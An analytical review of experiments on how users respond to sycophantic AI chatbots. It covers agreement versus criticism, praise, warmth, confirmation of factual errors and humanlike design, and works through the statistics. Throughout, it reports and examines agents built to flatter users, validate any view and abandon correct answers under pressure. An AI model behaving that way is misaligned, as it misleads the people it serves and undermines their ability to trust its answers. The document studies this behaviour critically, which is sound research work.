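Like Rehani and colleagues' comparison, these experiments can't separate the appeal of support from the dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral agent because participants often took neutral replies as support. That suggests many users expect an agent to tell them if they have done something wrong, and take its silence as approval.

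### When agreement looks like competence

The second route can be quite reasonable. Suppose you are 80% sure of your answer to a yes-or-no question, and you think an agent is equally likely to be an expert, right 90% of the time, or a guesser, right half the time. An expert will agree with you if you are both right or both wrong:

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74

A guesser agrees with you half the time. Therefore, if the agent agrees, the probability that it is an expert rises from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%.

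Disagreement lowers your estimate of the agent's ability by 16 points, while agreement raises it by only 10, because you were expecting agreement and learn less from it. A user who only wants to know how good the agent is could therefore punish disagreement more than they reward agreement, even if their feelings weren't hurt. This reasoning assumes that the agent would have disagreed if it had reached a different answer. If it agrees with everyone, you learn nothing about its ability when it agrees with you.

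Users seem to assume that an agreeable agent is objective more often than they should. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on real conflicts, 7% of participants who talked to the supportive agent spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the critical one, and the difference was not significant. One user said the supportive agent gave "helpful guidance free from bias", although its instructions had fixed its verdict before the conversation began.

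The ratings also fit this explanation. Participants rated their trust in the agent's ability by judging how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous it was, and the supportive agent scored higher in all three experiments. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues also found that supportive replies had more influence on participants who considered their adviser objective. However, participants rated objectivity after reading the reply, so some may have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them.

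The second route predicts higher ratings of ability, but such ratings don't prove it, because people who like an agent may rate it higher on everything. A direct test would measure how sure users were beforehand and check whether agreement raised ability ratings more among the confident ones.

There is also some evidence against this route. Johnson and Gardner cite an earlier finding that people considered a computer smarter when it criticised others than when it praised them. Criticism can make an adviser look discerning, at least when it is aimed at somebody else. In Miura and Nittono's animal game, students rated the silent computer's performance highest (4.31 out of 10) and the praising computer's lowest (3.43), though the difference was not statistically significant.

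### The cost of disagreeing

Naveed and Fain's November 2026 study provides the best evidence on the third route because it compared sycophantic agents with both a default agent and a more critical one. They built all four agents from the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and first tested them without human participants. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Extremely sycophantic |
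|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 50.1 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Accepted the user's framing of a situation | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |
| Right answer after repeated pressure | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Right answer to general questions without pressure | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |

The last row shows that the agents had about the same knowledge and differed mainly in whether they stood by it. The default agent was already quite sycophantic. In a test with two possible answers, the objective agent matched the user's opinion 54.8% of the time, the default agent 71.7% and the extreme sycophant 89.5%. An agent that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time.

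Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to one of the agents. Each person discussed three proposals with it: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective agent averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the default agent averaged 4.41 and 4.26. The objective agent also scored lower for respect, as described in the first section. Neither sycophantic agent scored significantly higher than the default on any of the three ratings.

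This is roughly what the third route predicts. Users rated an agent lower when it challenged them, but did not rate it detectably higher when it agreed with them more than they were used to. Cheng and colleagues' results can be read the same way. Their supportive agent endorsed users about as often as commercial models did when given the same conversations, so they in effect compared ordinary chatbot behaviour with condemnation.

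Neither study measured whether users felt threatened. The closest measure in this research is psychological reactance, which Sun and Wang included in their questionnaire, but their agents never argued against the user. Naveed and Fain measured users' confidence, which is a rough sign of whether a challenge unsettled them. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective agent and 3.6% of those with the default agent. But it also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the extreme sycophant, which users rated highly. Each agent had about 150 discussions, so 3.6% is only about five, and the overall difference between the four agents was just short of statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

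Participants changed their opinion rating about as often with the objective agent as with the others, in 36% to 39% of discussions. Approval didn't lead to longer conversations, which averaged from 3.28 exchanges with the extreme sycophant to 3.57 with the objective agent.

This study does not show that users prefer inaccurate agents. Software tested the agents' accuracy under pressure by asking them factual questions, whereas the participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree. Participants may never have seen a sycophantic agent abandon a correct answer, and so had no chance to hold that against it. Naveed and Fain make this point themselves, and cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. People may value truthfulness but not reward it in conversations where they can't tell whether an agent is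 truthful.

In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using feedback from one of the four agents. People who worked with the objective agent added an average of 14.7 words to their drafts, compared with 6.7 for the mild sycophant and about 9 for the other two. But the final drafts did not differ significantly in quality once the researchers allowed for the quality of the first ones. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average improvement ranged from 0.24 with the extreme sycophant to 0.34 with the objective agent.

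The emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Almost two thirds of the participants rated their English as advanced, and a language model graded the emails. All four agents, even the extreme sycophant, were also instructed to point out problems with clarity, grammar and tone. Naveed and Fain report ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust only for the discussions, so it isn't known whether the email writers also preferred the less critical agents.

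### Disagreement or coldness?

The objective agent had instructions to skip praise and be brief, while the sycophantic agents had instructions to be "warm, validating" and supportive, so they differed in manner as well as in how often they disagreed with users. If a user proposes a four-day week, the objective agent might reply, "That ignores hospitals, which need staff every day." A warmer agent could make the same objection by saying, "Many people would love the extra day off. How would it work in hospitals, which need staff every day?" Users who rated the first reply as less respectful might have had no complaint about the second.

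Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether users objected to the disagreement, the way the agent expressed it, or both. The two are confounded because they changed together in the study. Separating their effects takes at least four agents: one that agrees warmly, one that agrees coolly, one that disagrees warmly and one that disagrees coolly.

Cheng and colleagues tested these four combinations in their first experiment, using a warm style that imitated a close friend. The table shows how much better the supportive reply did than the critical one in each style. The warm-style figures are calculated from estimates in the preprint.

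| Outcome | Impersonal style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Trust in the agent's ability | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in the agent's integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.26 |

When both replies were warm, people trusted the integrity of the critical one as much as that of the supportive one. Warmth raised trust in the critical reply by about 0.4 points and lowered trust in the supportive reply by about 0.2, perhaps because friendly chat added to full support seemed overdone. Yet warmth made almost no difference to the first row. People who read a warm criticism were about as ready to accept that they had been wrong as people who read one without the warmth.

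This also counts against the first route, in which feeling in the right makes people trust the agent. The warm supportive reply made people feel much more in the right than the warm critical one did, but they trusted the agent's integrity no more and its ability hardly any more. However, the estimates are imprecise, and of these outcomes, only integrity differed significantly between the styles in the published analysis. The participants were also imagining someone else's conflict.

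Coldness can't explain everything, because users who discussed their own conflicts still trusted the supportive agent's integrity more, by 0.45 points, even though both agents had the same instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic. The two agents may still not have felt equally warm, since it is hard to sound kind while maintaining that someone's behaviour was morally unacceptable. People may also forgive a friendly critic more easily when the criticism is of someone else's behaviour.

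## When agreement makes an agent seem insincere

An agent may agree with a user because the user is right, and it may praise a user because it is polite to everyone. When it does both, the user can explain both by concluding that its makers designed it to please. A user who concludes this no longer believes that the agent agrees with them and suspects that it wants something from them, which is a reason to doubt its other replies too.

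### How two pleasing cues suggest a motive

Some invented numbers show why the combination matters. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a company designed its chatbot to please people. A chatbot of that kind would agree with 90% of users' opinions and praise 90% of their messages, while an impartial one would agree with 60% and praise 30%. If the chatbot both agrees and praises, the probability that it is a pleaser is

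(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.162 / 0.306

or about 53%. If it praises the user but doesn't agree, the probability is 16%, because a pleaser would rarely miss a chance to agree. If it agrees but never praises, the probability is 5%. Either cue without the other can therefore leave the user less suspicious than before.

The Social Sycophancy Scale provides some evidence that people react to a chatbot's apparent motive. Readers trusted a chatbot less if it seemed obsequious, while agreement had almost no relation to trust. But obsequiousness and agreement were correlated (0.61 in the second study by Rehani and colleagues and 0.49 in the third), so obsequiousness may have hidden a positive effect of agreement on trust.

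A partial correlation can check this. It relates two ratings after removing what each shares with a third. For trust (T) and agreement (A), with obsequiousness (O) removed, the formula is

(r_TA − r_TO × r_AO) / √((1 − r_TO²)(1 − r_AO²))

and the correlations from the second study give

(−0.01 + 0.26 × 0.61) / √((1 − 0.26²)(1 − 0.61²)) ≈ 0.19

In the third study, among chatbots that seemed equally eager to please, readers put slightly more trust in those that agreed more (a correlation of 0.23). This doesn't show that agreement caused the trust, and the readers were judging replies to somebody else.

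The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues provides better causal evidence, because everyone talked to the same sycophantic agent and only the banner above the chat differed. The warning lowered trust in both the agent's performance (d = −0.11) and its moral character. A longer warning that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being didn't lower trust any further, and a banner that said only "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. These effects are small, but suspicion users form themselves may be stronger than suspicion prompted by a notice.

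Some users come to distrust a chatbot's agreement on their own. One student in the machine-learning experiment by Bo and colleagues said that "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt" and would have preferred a rude chatbot. On Reddit, people complained that ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 1.3% of the discussions they collected mentioned such a loss of trust.

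### Crossing stance with praise

Sun and Wang's experiment on self-driving cars is the main test of how agreement and praise work together. The agent either adapted its stance to the user's or kept it consistent, and in each case it either praised the user or stayed neutral.

The adaptive agents had instructions to start with a balanced view, then shift towards the user's opinion and support it "even if they express biased or uninformed opinions", without offering counterarguments. The consistent agents had instructions to acknowledge the user's opinion but always give both advantages and disadvantages. The praising agents had to be warm, ask follow-up questions and use phrases such as "I'm so glad you brought that up". The neutral agents were closer to cold, as they had to use detached, authoritative language and avoid apologies, hedging and even "please" and "thank you".

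In sample conversations, both adaptive agents took the user's side but sounded different. The praising agent told a user who distrusted self-driving cars, "That's such a brilliant perspective!" and added that research supported the user's view. The agent with the neutral manner told an enthusiast, "Available data supports your observation," which reads like a report of the evidence.

The table gives the average authenticity ratings on a seven-point scale.

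| Manner | Adaptive stance | Consistent stance | Effect of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

An interaction is the amount by which one factor changes the effect of another. Here it is the effect of adapting when the agent praised the user, minus the effect of adapting when it didn't:

With praise: 3.55 − 4.03 = −0.48

Without praise: 4.09 − 3.71 = +0.38

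Interaction: −0.48 − 0.38 = −0.86

Praise thus shifted the effect of adapting by 0.86 points, from a gain in authenticity to a loss. It made the adaptive agent seem 0.54 points less authentic and the consistent agent 0.32 points more authentic. Averaged across the conditions with and without praise, adapting changed authenticity by only −0.05 points, so an experiment that varied stance alone would have found almost no effect.

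Participants' comments fit the ratings. Of the roughly 56 people who talked to the praising adaptive agent, 26 expressed scepticism. One called the agent "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man. By contrast, a man who talked to the adaptive agent with the neutral manner thought it agreed because "I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Not everyone noticed the combination of praise and agreement, though. A 69-year-old man said his praising adaptive agent had "pleasantly countered my statements", although it had instructions not to.

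Based on the invented numbers above, the agent with both pleasing cues should seem least authentic, and it did. But the agent with neither cue should seem most authentic, since the chance that it is a pleaser is only about 1%, and it came third out of four. This may be because agents that merely seem like machines also score low on the authenticity scale. A detached agent that never says "thank you" can seem artificial without seeming to have a motive. Suspicion of a motive may therefore explain only one of the two low scores in the table.

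### How firm the interaction is

The interaction is statistically significant (p = 0.033) but explains only about 2% of the variation in authenticity that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The two gaps that make it up are less certain. Each average has a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another. For the praising agents, the standard errors were 0.19 and 0.21, so the margin of error on the gap between them is roughly

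1.96 × √(0.19² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.55

The true effect of adapting could be anywhere from about −1.0 to +0.1. For the neutral agents, the range is about −0.2 to +0.9. Both ranges include zero, although an early version of the paper describes the first effect as significant. The data support the claim that praise changes the effect of adapting, but they don't firmly establish either effect separately.

It is also unclear how much participants noticed the praise. They rated the praising agents only 0.16 points higher for friendliness and praise. If they barely noticed the difference, it is unlikely to have reversed their reaction to agreement. However, the significance test in the early version of the paper (F = 9.18) would need a gap of nearly half a point, so one of the published averages may be a misprint. A pretest with 98 people also found a much larger gap, 5.22 against 4.52. The rating scale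 also covered how empathetic, warm and open the agent seemed, so it is a poor measure of whether people noticed the compliments.

Sun told the University of Florida that changes of stance are harder to notice in a neutral tone, and the authenticity ratings fit this view. But the published check on stance compares both adaptive agents with both consistent ones, so it shows that people noticed some adaptation overall, but not whether they noticed it less in a neutral tone.

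### Did trust fall?

Sun and Wang conclude that agents that praise users lose their trust when they also adapt their stance to the user's. But they report no average trust ratings for the four agents, so there is no direct evidence that trust fell. Their conclusion comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much the agent's behaviour affects trust through authenticity. It multiplies the behaviour's effect on authenticity by the association between authenticity and trust.

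For cognitive trust, meaning trust in the agent's competence and reliability, the interaction carried through authenticity was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to −0.01. Since the interaction for authenticity itself was −0.86, each point of authenticity went with about 0.16 / 0.86 ≈ 0.19 points of trust. The implied effects of adapting are then

With praise: −0.48 × 0.19 ≈ −0.09

Without praise: +0.38 × 0.19 ≈ +0.07

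Both are less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. They also depend on the assumption that authenticity affects trust. Participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, and those who trusted the agent for other reasons may have been more likely to call it authentic. The intervals for the two other outcomes, affective trust (whether the agent seems caring) and the intention to keep using it, look too narrow. For affective trust, the estimate is −0.14 with a standard error of 0.08, which would normally give an interval that is about twice as wide as the one reported and probably includes zero.

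Adapting also helped trust by lowering psychological reactance. Participants' reactance averaged 2.09 towards the adaptive agents and 2.75 towards the consistent ones (p = 0.004). The consistent agents had no instructions to argue against anyone, but a balanced answer can feel like opposition to someone with a firm view. When an enthusiast called driverless cars the future, the consistent agent with the neutral manner raised concerns about cybersecurity, reliability and public acceptance.

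Through lower reactance, adapting had an estimated effect of +0.25 on cognitive trust (interval 0.08 to 0.42) and +0.15 on the intention to keep using the agent (0.05 to 0.28). The estimate for affective trust was −0.01, and its interval, −0.07 to 0.04, includes zero. Sun and Wang still treat their hypothesis about reactance and trust as supported. Less irritation went with more confidence in the agent's competence, but there is no sign that it made the agent seem more caring.

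Praise raised social presence from 3.56 to 4.10 (p = 0.01). Through social presence, it was also linked to higher affective trust (+0.27, interval 0.06 to 0.50) and cognitive trust (+0.16, interval 0.03 to 0.32).

By these estimates, the praising agent could have lost a little trust by seeming less authentic and gained more by causing less irritation (reactance). The figures come from separate analyses whose mediating factors probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. But the gain is nearly three times the loss, so adapting quite possibly raised trust overall even when the agent praised the user. Average trust ratings for the four agents would show whether it did.

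### When the agreement is factually wrong

In Sun and Wang's experiment, the agents took sides on a question that has no agreed answer. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, tested agreement with factual mistakes. The 100 participants answered three questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and the other half used a customised version instructed never to contradict the user and to offer "praise, support, and agreement at all times".

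For each of three questions, participants gave a first answer, could consult the chatbot, and then gave a final answer. Only the first question required them to use the chatbot. Someone who guessed that Napoleon died in August could get the customised version to confirm this, although he died in May.

Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 (94%) used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 (58%) with the sycophantic version. The gap is 36 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15. Participants also rated their trust in language models before and after the task, using eight statements on a five-point scale. Trust fell on every statement in the sycophantic group, always by less than a point, and rose in the standard group.

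The behavioural measure is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, because people could follow a chatbot that agreed with them just by keeping their first answer. Some of the 29 may have trusted themselves rather than the chatbot, so the 58% figure could overstate how much people relied on it.

Carro also tried to find out whether people objected to the errors or to the agreement. Half of each group saw the correct answer after each question. Among people who used the sycophantic chatbot, stated trust fell significantly if they saw the answers (p = 0.002) but not if they didn't (p = 0.26). Carro concludes that trust suffered whether or not people could check the answers, but these tests support that conclusion only for people who could. With about 25 people in each subgroup, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop among those who couldn't.

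In the subgroup that never saw the answers, 16 people followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout, yet in their comments 15 of them described its responses as unreliable and inaccurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them. This suggests that people can become suspicious of agreement without knowing the right answer, at least when the agreement is this blatant.

Several features of the experiment limit what it can prove about ordinary chatbots. Carro excluded 70 of the 170 participants, some for not following instructions and others because their customised chatbot had corrected them instead of agreeing. The second reason applied to only one group, so the groups may have differed in more than their chatbot. Participants also knew they were using an unusual version, and 38% said they would use language models again under different conditions, such as with the standard ChatGPT. The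 customised version combined praise, enthusiasm and false agreement, and Carro acknowledges that the experiment can't show which of these people distrusted.

### Why other experiments find more trust

Several experiments have found that people trust an agent more when it agrees with them. The one that differs most from Carro's set-up is reported in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025). In that experiment, 1,000 people in Britain discussed a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with an agent that argued for one side. The researchers chose the side at random, and the agent had no instructions to change it. Any agreement with a participant was therefore due to chance, and the agent gave no sign of changing its view to please anyone. The more strongly participants favoured a proposal beforehand, the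 more they trusted an agent that argued for it (r = 0.29) and the less they trusted one that argued against it (r = −0.24). They also rated agents on their own side as more competent and warmer.

No experiment has directly tested why the results differ, so the explanation below is an interpretation. The table compares the experiments on four features that could explain the difference.

| Experiment | Visible errors | Personal stakes | Manner of the agreeable agent | Comparison agent | Trust in the agreeable agent |
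|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro | Often | Low | Heavy praise | Default | Lower |
| Sun and Wang, praise | Rarely | Low | Praise and warmth | Balanced, with praise | Slightly lower, but only through authenticity |
| Sun and Wang, neutral manner | Rarely | Low | Detached | Balanced, detached | Slightly higher through authenticity |
| Eder and colleagues | Rarely | Low | Outgoing or reserved | Opposing | Higher |
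| Cheng and colleagues, own conflict | Rarely | High | Polite and empathic | Critical | Higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Rarely | Low | Warm and validating | Default | No clear difference |

The findings probably differ largely because the studies used different comparison agents. Agreement raised trust most clearly when the comparison agent opposed or criticised the user, so part of the apparent benefit may come from opposition lowering trust. Compared with a default agent, very agreeable agents gained no trust or lost some.

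Trust also seems to depend on whether users can see the agent's errors. Carro's experiment and the policy discussions run by Naveed and Fain both compared a default agent with one designed to agree with and validate users almost no matter what, but trust fell only in Carro's. The most obvious difference is that Carro's questions had correct answers, which half the participants saw. The experiments also used different models, two years apart, and Carro's participants knew that their chatbot was a special version, so the comparison is only suggestive.

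However, an error has to be visible to the user, as Bo and colleagues' experiment with novices showed. One student gave the chatbot that corrected them a lower reliability rating because it had identified a problem that the student still didn't believe existed.

The evidence on praise is more consistent. It includes Sun and Wang's interaction and Yu and Rau's trust curve, which had turned downwards by the level at which praise appears. In the imagined conflicts that Cheng and colleagues used, supportive replies were rated higher in integrity when the style was impersonal, but not when it was warm. This interaction (−0.63) is in the same direction as Sun and Wang's and comes from direct ratings of trust. But the warm style didn't consist mainly of praise, so it may have aroused suspicion for a different reason.

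Personal stakes are the least supported explanation. People might welcome agreement more when their own conduct is in question, and so look less closely at why the agent agrees. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the supportive agent's advantage in perceived integrity was no larger when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's.

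## What makes an agent seem like a machine

An agent can seem artificial without seeming insincere, but "artificial" is ambiguous. Someone who says a chatbot is like a machine may mean that it sounds mechanical, that it has no will or opinions of its own, or that it is impartial because it has no feelings or interests. People usually mean the first two as complaints, but impartiality is a reason to trust an agent.

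### Three kinds of machine-likeness

Suppose a user asks an agent which of two flats to rent. The agent sounds mechanical if all its replies have the same opening, layout and closing question. It seems to have no opinions if it recommends the flat by the park, then switches as soon as the user leans towards the other one. It seems impartial if the user thinks it has no reason to mislead them because it isn't an estate agent. An agent can give one of these impressions without the others. For example, an agent with formulaic replies could still stick to its recommendation.

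Constant agreement could contribute to all three impressions. If an agent agrees with 95% of what a user says, the user can predict its verdict 95% of the time without reading the reply, and such predictable replies may sound mechanical even when they are well written. Disagreeing with the user is also the clearest sign that an agent has its own opinions, and an agent that always agrees never shows it.

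Users who assume that machines are impartial may find an agent's agreement more convincing than a friend's. They may suspect that a friend is agreeing to avoid an argument. A machine doesn't seem to have that motive, so they may take its agreement as an independent judgement, at least until they suspect that a company designed the agent to please.

Researchers have tested these links only indirectly. Sun and Wang's agents felt more like human contact when they gave praise, so an agent can please users without sounding mechanical. Disagreement can also seem mechanical, perhaps because an agent that always objects is as predictable as one that always agrees. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), three participants whose chatbot opposed their views found it pushy or rigid, which made it seem less human, while another said it was almost like talking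 to a well-informed person.

The evidence that resistance makes an agent seem to have a will comes from users' accounts. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes people's conversations with a chatbot called Day. One man was startled when Day resisted him and recalled thinking, "oh, this is different", because he was used to chatbots that behaved like obedient tools. But taking the lead didn't always make Day seem less mechanical. According to one comment, Day had more control over the conversation than the user, but according to another, it kept asking a question, getting an answer and repeating the answer back.

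People may consider a machine impartial before they have seen how it behaves. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), one participant suggested that using AI in interviews could reduce the bias that arises when two people have something in common. The paper attributes this view to an assumption that algorithms are neutral rather than to the bot's behavior. Another participant thought the bot had introduced its own bias.

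Reminding people they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to strengthen their belief in its impartiality. In the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the AI-only banner had no detectable effect on perceived objectivity, presumably because participants already knew what they were talking to. Agreement doesn't clearly strengthen the belief either, since participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* called the supportive and critical agents objective about equally often.

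### What companion users say

People who talk to an agent every day have more chances to notice that it never disagrees. For *The Real Her?*, Zhang and Li (2025) interviewed 14 women in China, mostly in their early twenties, who said they were in a romantic or intimate relationship with an AI companion.

One woman, who had used AI companions for a year, complained that AI was "always in a service mode" and never challenged her or said anything unexpected. Another, who had used them for two years, could also predict the replies, but she complained mainly that the agent was passive. She wanted it to ask more questions and start conversations instead of waiting for her to lead. An agent that took more initiative might not satisfy the first woman, because it could ask questions and still agree with all her answers.

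Other women liked how undemanding their companions were. One wanted comfort, not advice, and was glad the AI didn't interfere with her decisions. Another said being in complete control made the relationship feel "secure but also less dynamic". Even the woman who complained about service mode considered AI boyfriends more attentive and empathetic than real ones. Two others valued what they saw as the AI's neutrality, and one of them asked for its opinion when polarised arguments on social media overwhelmed her.

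For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 users of Replika, an app marketed for companionship, and 101 users of ChatGPT, and interviewed 15 people from each group. All those surveyed used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. Here too, users liked some humanlike qualities, such as personalised responses, but also qualities no person has, including what the researchers call "inexhaustible tolerance". One ChatGPT user said that nobody would put up with someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. A Replika user whose disability often kept her at home liked that her companion would probably never reject her.

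Part of the agent's appeal for these users was that it had no needs of its own, and they could be upset when it seemed to have a will. One Replika user asked her companion whether, if it loved her unconditionally, it should tell her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted to go on holiday for a week or two. She was heartbroken and begged for forgiveness, then erased the exchange from its memory.

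These accounts show what some users notice and how they explain it, but they can't establish that constant agreement made an agent seem passive or mechanical. The interviewees also complained about forgetfulness and unnatural voices, which could have the same effect. Zhang and Li recruited people who had been using their chatbots for at least two weeks, and Manoli and colleagues recruited people who had been using theirs for at least a month, so anyone who found a compliant agent intolerable had probably already stopped using it.

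### Too little personality, or too much

An agent could also seem mechanical because it shows too little personality. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2026) tested this by giving 150 US adults up to ten minutes each to plan a day trip to New York with one of three GPT-4o agents, 50 people per agent. They set one agent low, one medium and one high on all of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

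Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* gives examples of the agents' replies. Asked about cultural activities in Manhattan, all three agents suggested a Broadway show and the Museum of Modern Art. The low agent named them and asked whether either appealed. The medium agent added a few words about each, and the high agent began, "Manhattan is like a cultural playground! How exciting!"

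The table gives average ratings, except for likeability, which is given as a median. The last column shows which agents the medium one beat by a statistically significant margin.

| Measure | Low | Medium | High | Medium rated higher than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 | Low and high |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.00 | 4.80 | 4.30 | Low and high |
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 | Low |
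| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 | Low |
| Intention to adopt (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 | Low |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 | Low |

The paper's abstract says that the medium agent significantly outperformed both extremes on all six measures, but it significantly outperformed the high agent only on intelligence and likeability. For trust, the gap between the medium and high agents was 0.27 points, with a margin of error of about 0.39, so the experiment doesn't show whether a very expressive personality reduces trust. The low and high agents didn't differ significantly on any measure, including human-likeness.

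Participants commented that the low agent was flat and had little personality. Some liked the high agent, but one found it "exhausting", compared it to a teenage cheerleader and said that this made the AI less authentic and credible. Desai told Northeastern Global News that "nobody likes a try-hard" and that people probably disliked a machine that was obviously trying to be human. This is plausible, but the questionnaire had no question about whether the agents seemed to be trying too hard.

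Expressing personality is different from agreeing with users. Planning a day out gives an agent little to disagree about, and the researchers designed all three agents to affirm what users contributed. Agreeableness also changed along with four other traits, and Rahman and Desai acknowledge that praise and sycophancy may have changed too. The low agent's low conscientiousness and low emotional stability describe someone careless and anxious, not just quieter, which could explain why people thought it less intelligent than the medium agent.

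The news report's headline finding, that people prefer chatbots with personalities like their own, has weaker support. Rahman and Desai scored each agent 1, 3 or 5 on every trait and measured how closely it matched the user:

match = 1 − √(sum of the five squared differences) / √80

Users' own scores also ran from 1 to 5, so nobody could be more than 2 points from the medium agent on any trait. The lowest possible match with that agent was therefore

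1 − √(5 × 2²) / √80 = 0.5

whereas a match with either of the other agents could fall to 0. Well-matched users had therefore mostly talked to the medium agent, and they may have rated it highly for reasons that had nothing to do with the match. Once the researchers took account of which agent people had used, the match explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, and less than 2% for the other measures they report.

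### Humanlike design in different countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human characteristics to nonhuman things. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. Although they knew it was a chatbot, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike.

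The researchers asked what made the chatbot seem human or not. People most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious when asked directly. Ratings of human-likeness may therefore depend mostly on whether an agent sounds mechanical and little on whether it seems to have a mind or will. The percentages for what people mentioned are approximate, because a language model sorted the answers and even the human coders often disagreed about how to classify them.

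The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two aspects of the chatbot:

- **Design.** The humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied its speed and the length of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style.
- **Sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version was factual and focused on the task.

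Compared with the version that was machine-like in both respects, humanlike design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. The two together raised ratings by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects. Perceived intelligence and competence didn't change significantly.

To measure trust by behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot and keep the rest. The chatbot received triple the points sent and decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly as much to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (d = 0.002), and the researchers could rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Trust scores on the questionnaire didn't rise significantly either.

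The points game measures whether people expect a chatbot to share, which isn't the same as relying on its advice. The researchers also told participants that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, which may have made all the versions seem equally selfish. Still, the game and the questionnaire gave the same overall result. Humanlike design did increase engagement, since people wrote more to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one (d = 0.25). But the most humanlike version also wrote longer messages, so users may have been matching their length.

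The results varied by country. The version that was both humanlike and sociable seemed significantly more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. In Brazil, humanlike versions also made people write more, report more trust in questionnaires, feel more inclined to use the AI again and see it more as a friend, but people did not send more points. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but a factual manner lowered self-reported trust, willingness to use the AI again and the sense that it could be a friend.

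Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe these country results as exploratory. With about 100 people per version in each country, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. They also made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the machine-like one on six outcomes in six countries. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of these would be significant by chance even if humanlike design had no effect. The Brazilian result is more convincing than an isolated finding because several measures moved in the same direction, but they all came from the same people, so they aren't independent confirmations.

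### Whether human-likeness leads to trust

In *Vibe Check*, participants rated the medium agent higher than the low one for human-likeness, intelligence and trust. In the cross-national experiment, the humanlike chatbots seemed more human, but no more intelligent, competent or trustworthy. The simplest explanation for both results is that people trust an agent more when it seems more capable, and that human-likeness is largely a separate impression. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, similarly found that trust was related to perceived competence but not significantly to human-likeness.

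Human-likeness may matter more for emotional trust than for trust in a chatbot's performance. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users attributed much more of a mind to their chatbot than ChatGPT users did (5.71 versus 3.81). The two groups trusted their chatbots' performance about equally (4.54 and 4.49), but Replika users reported more emotional trust (5.72 versus 4.03). Replika users were also more inclined to see human qualities in technology generally, so the app's humanlike design may not have caused the difference.

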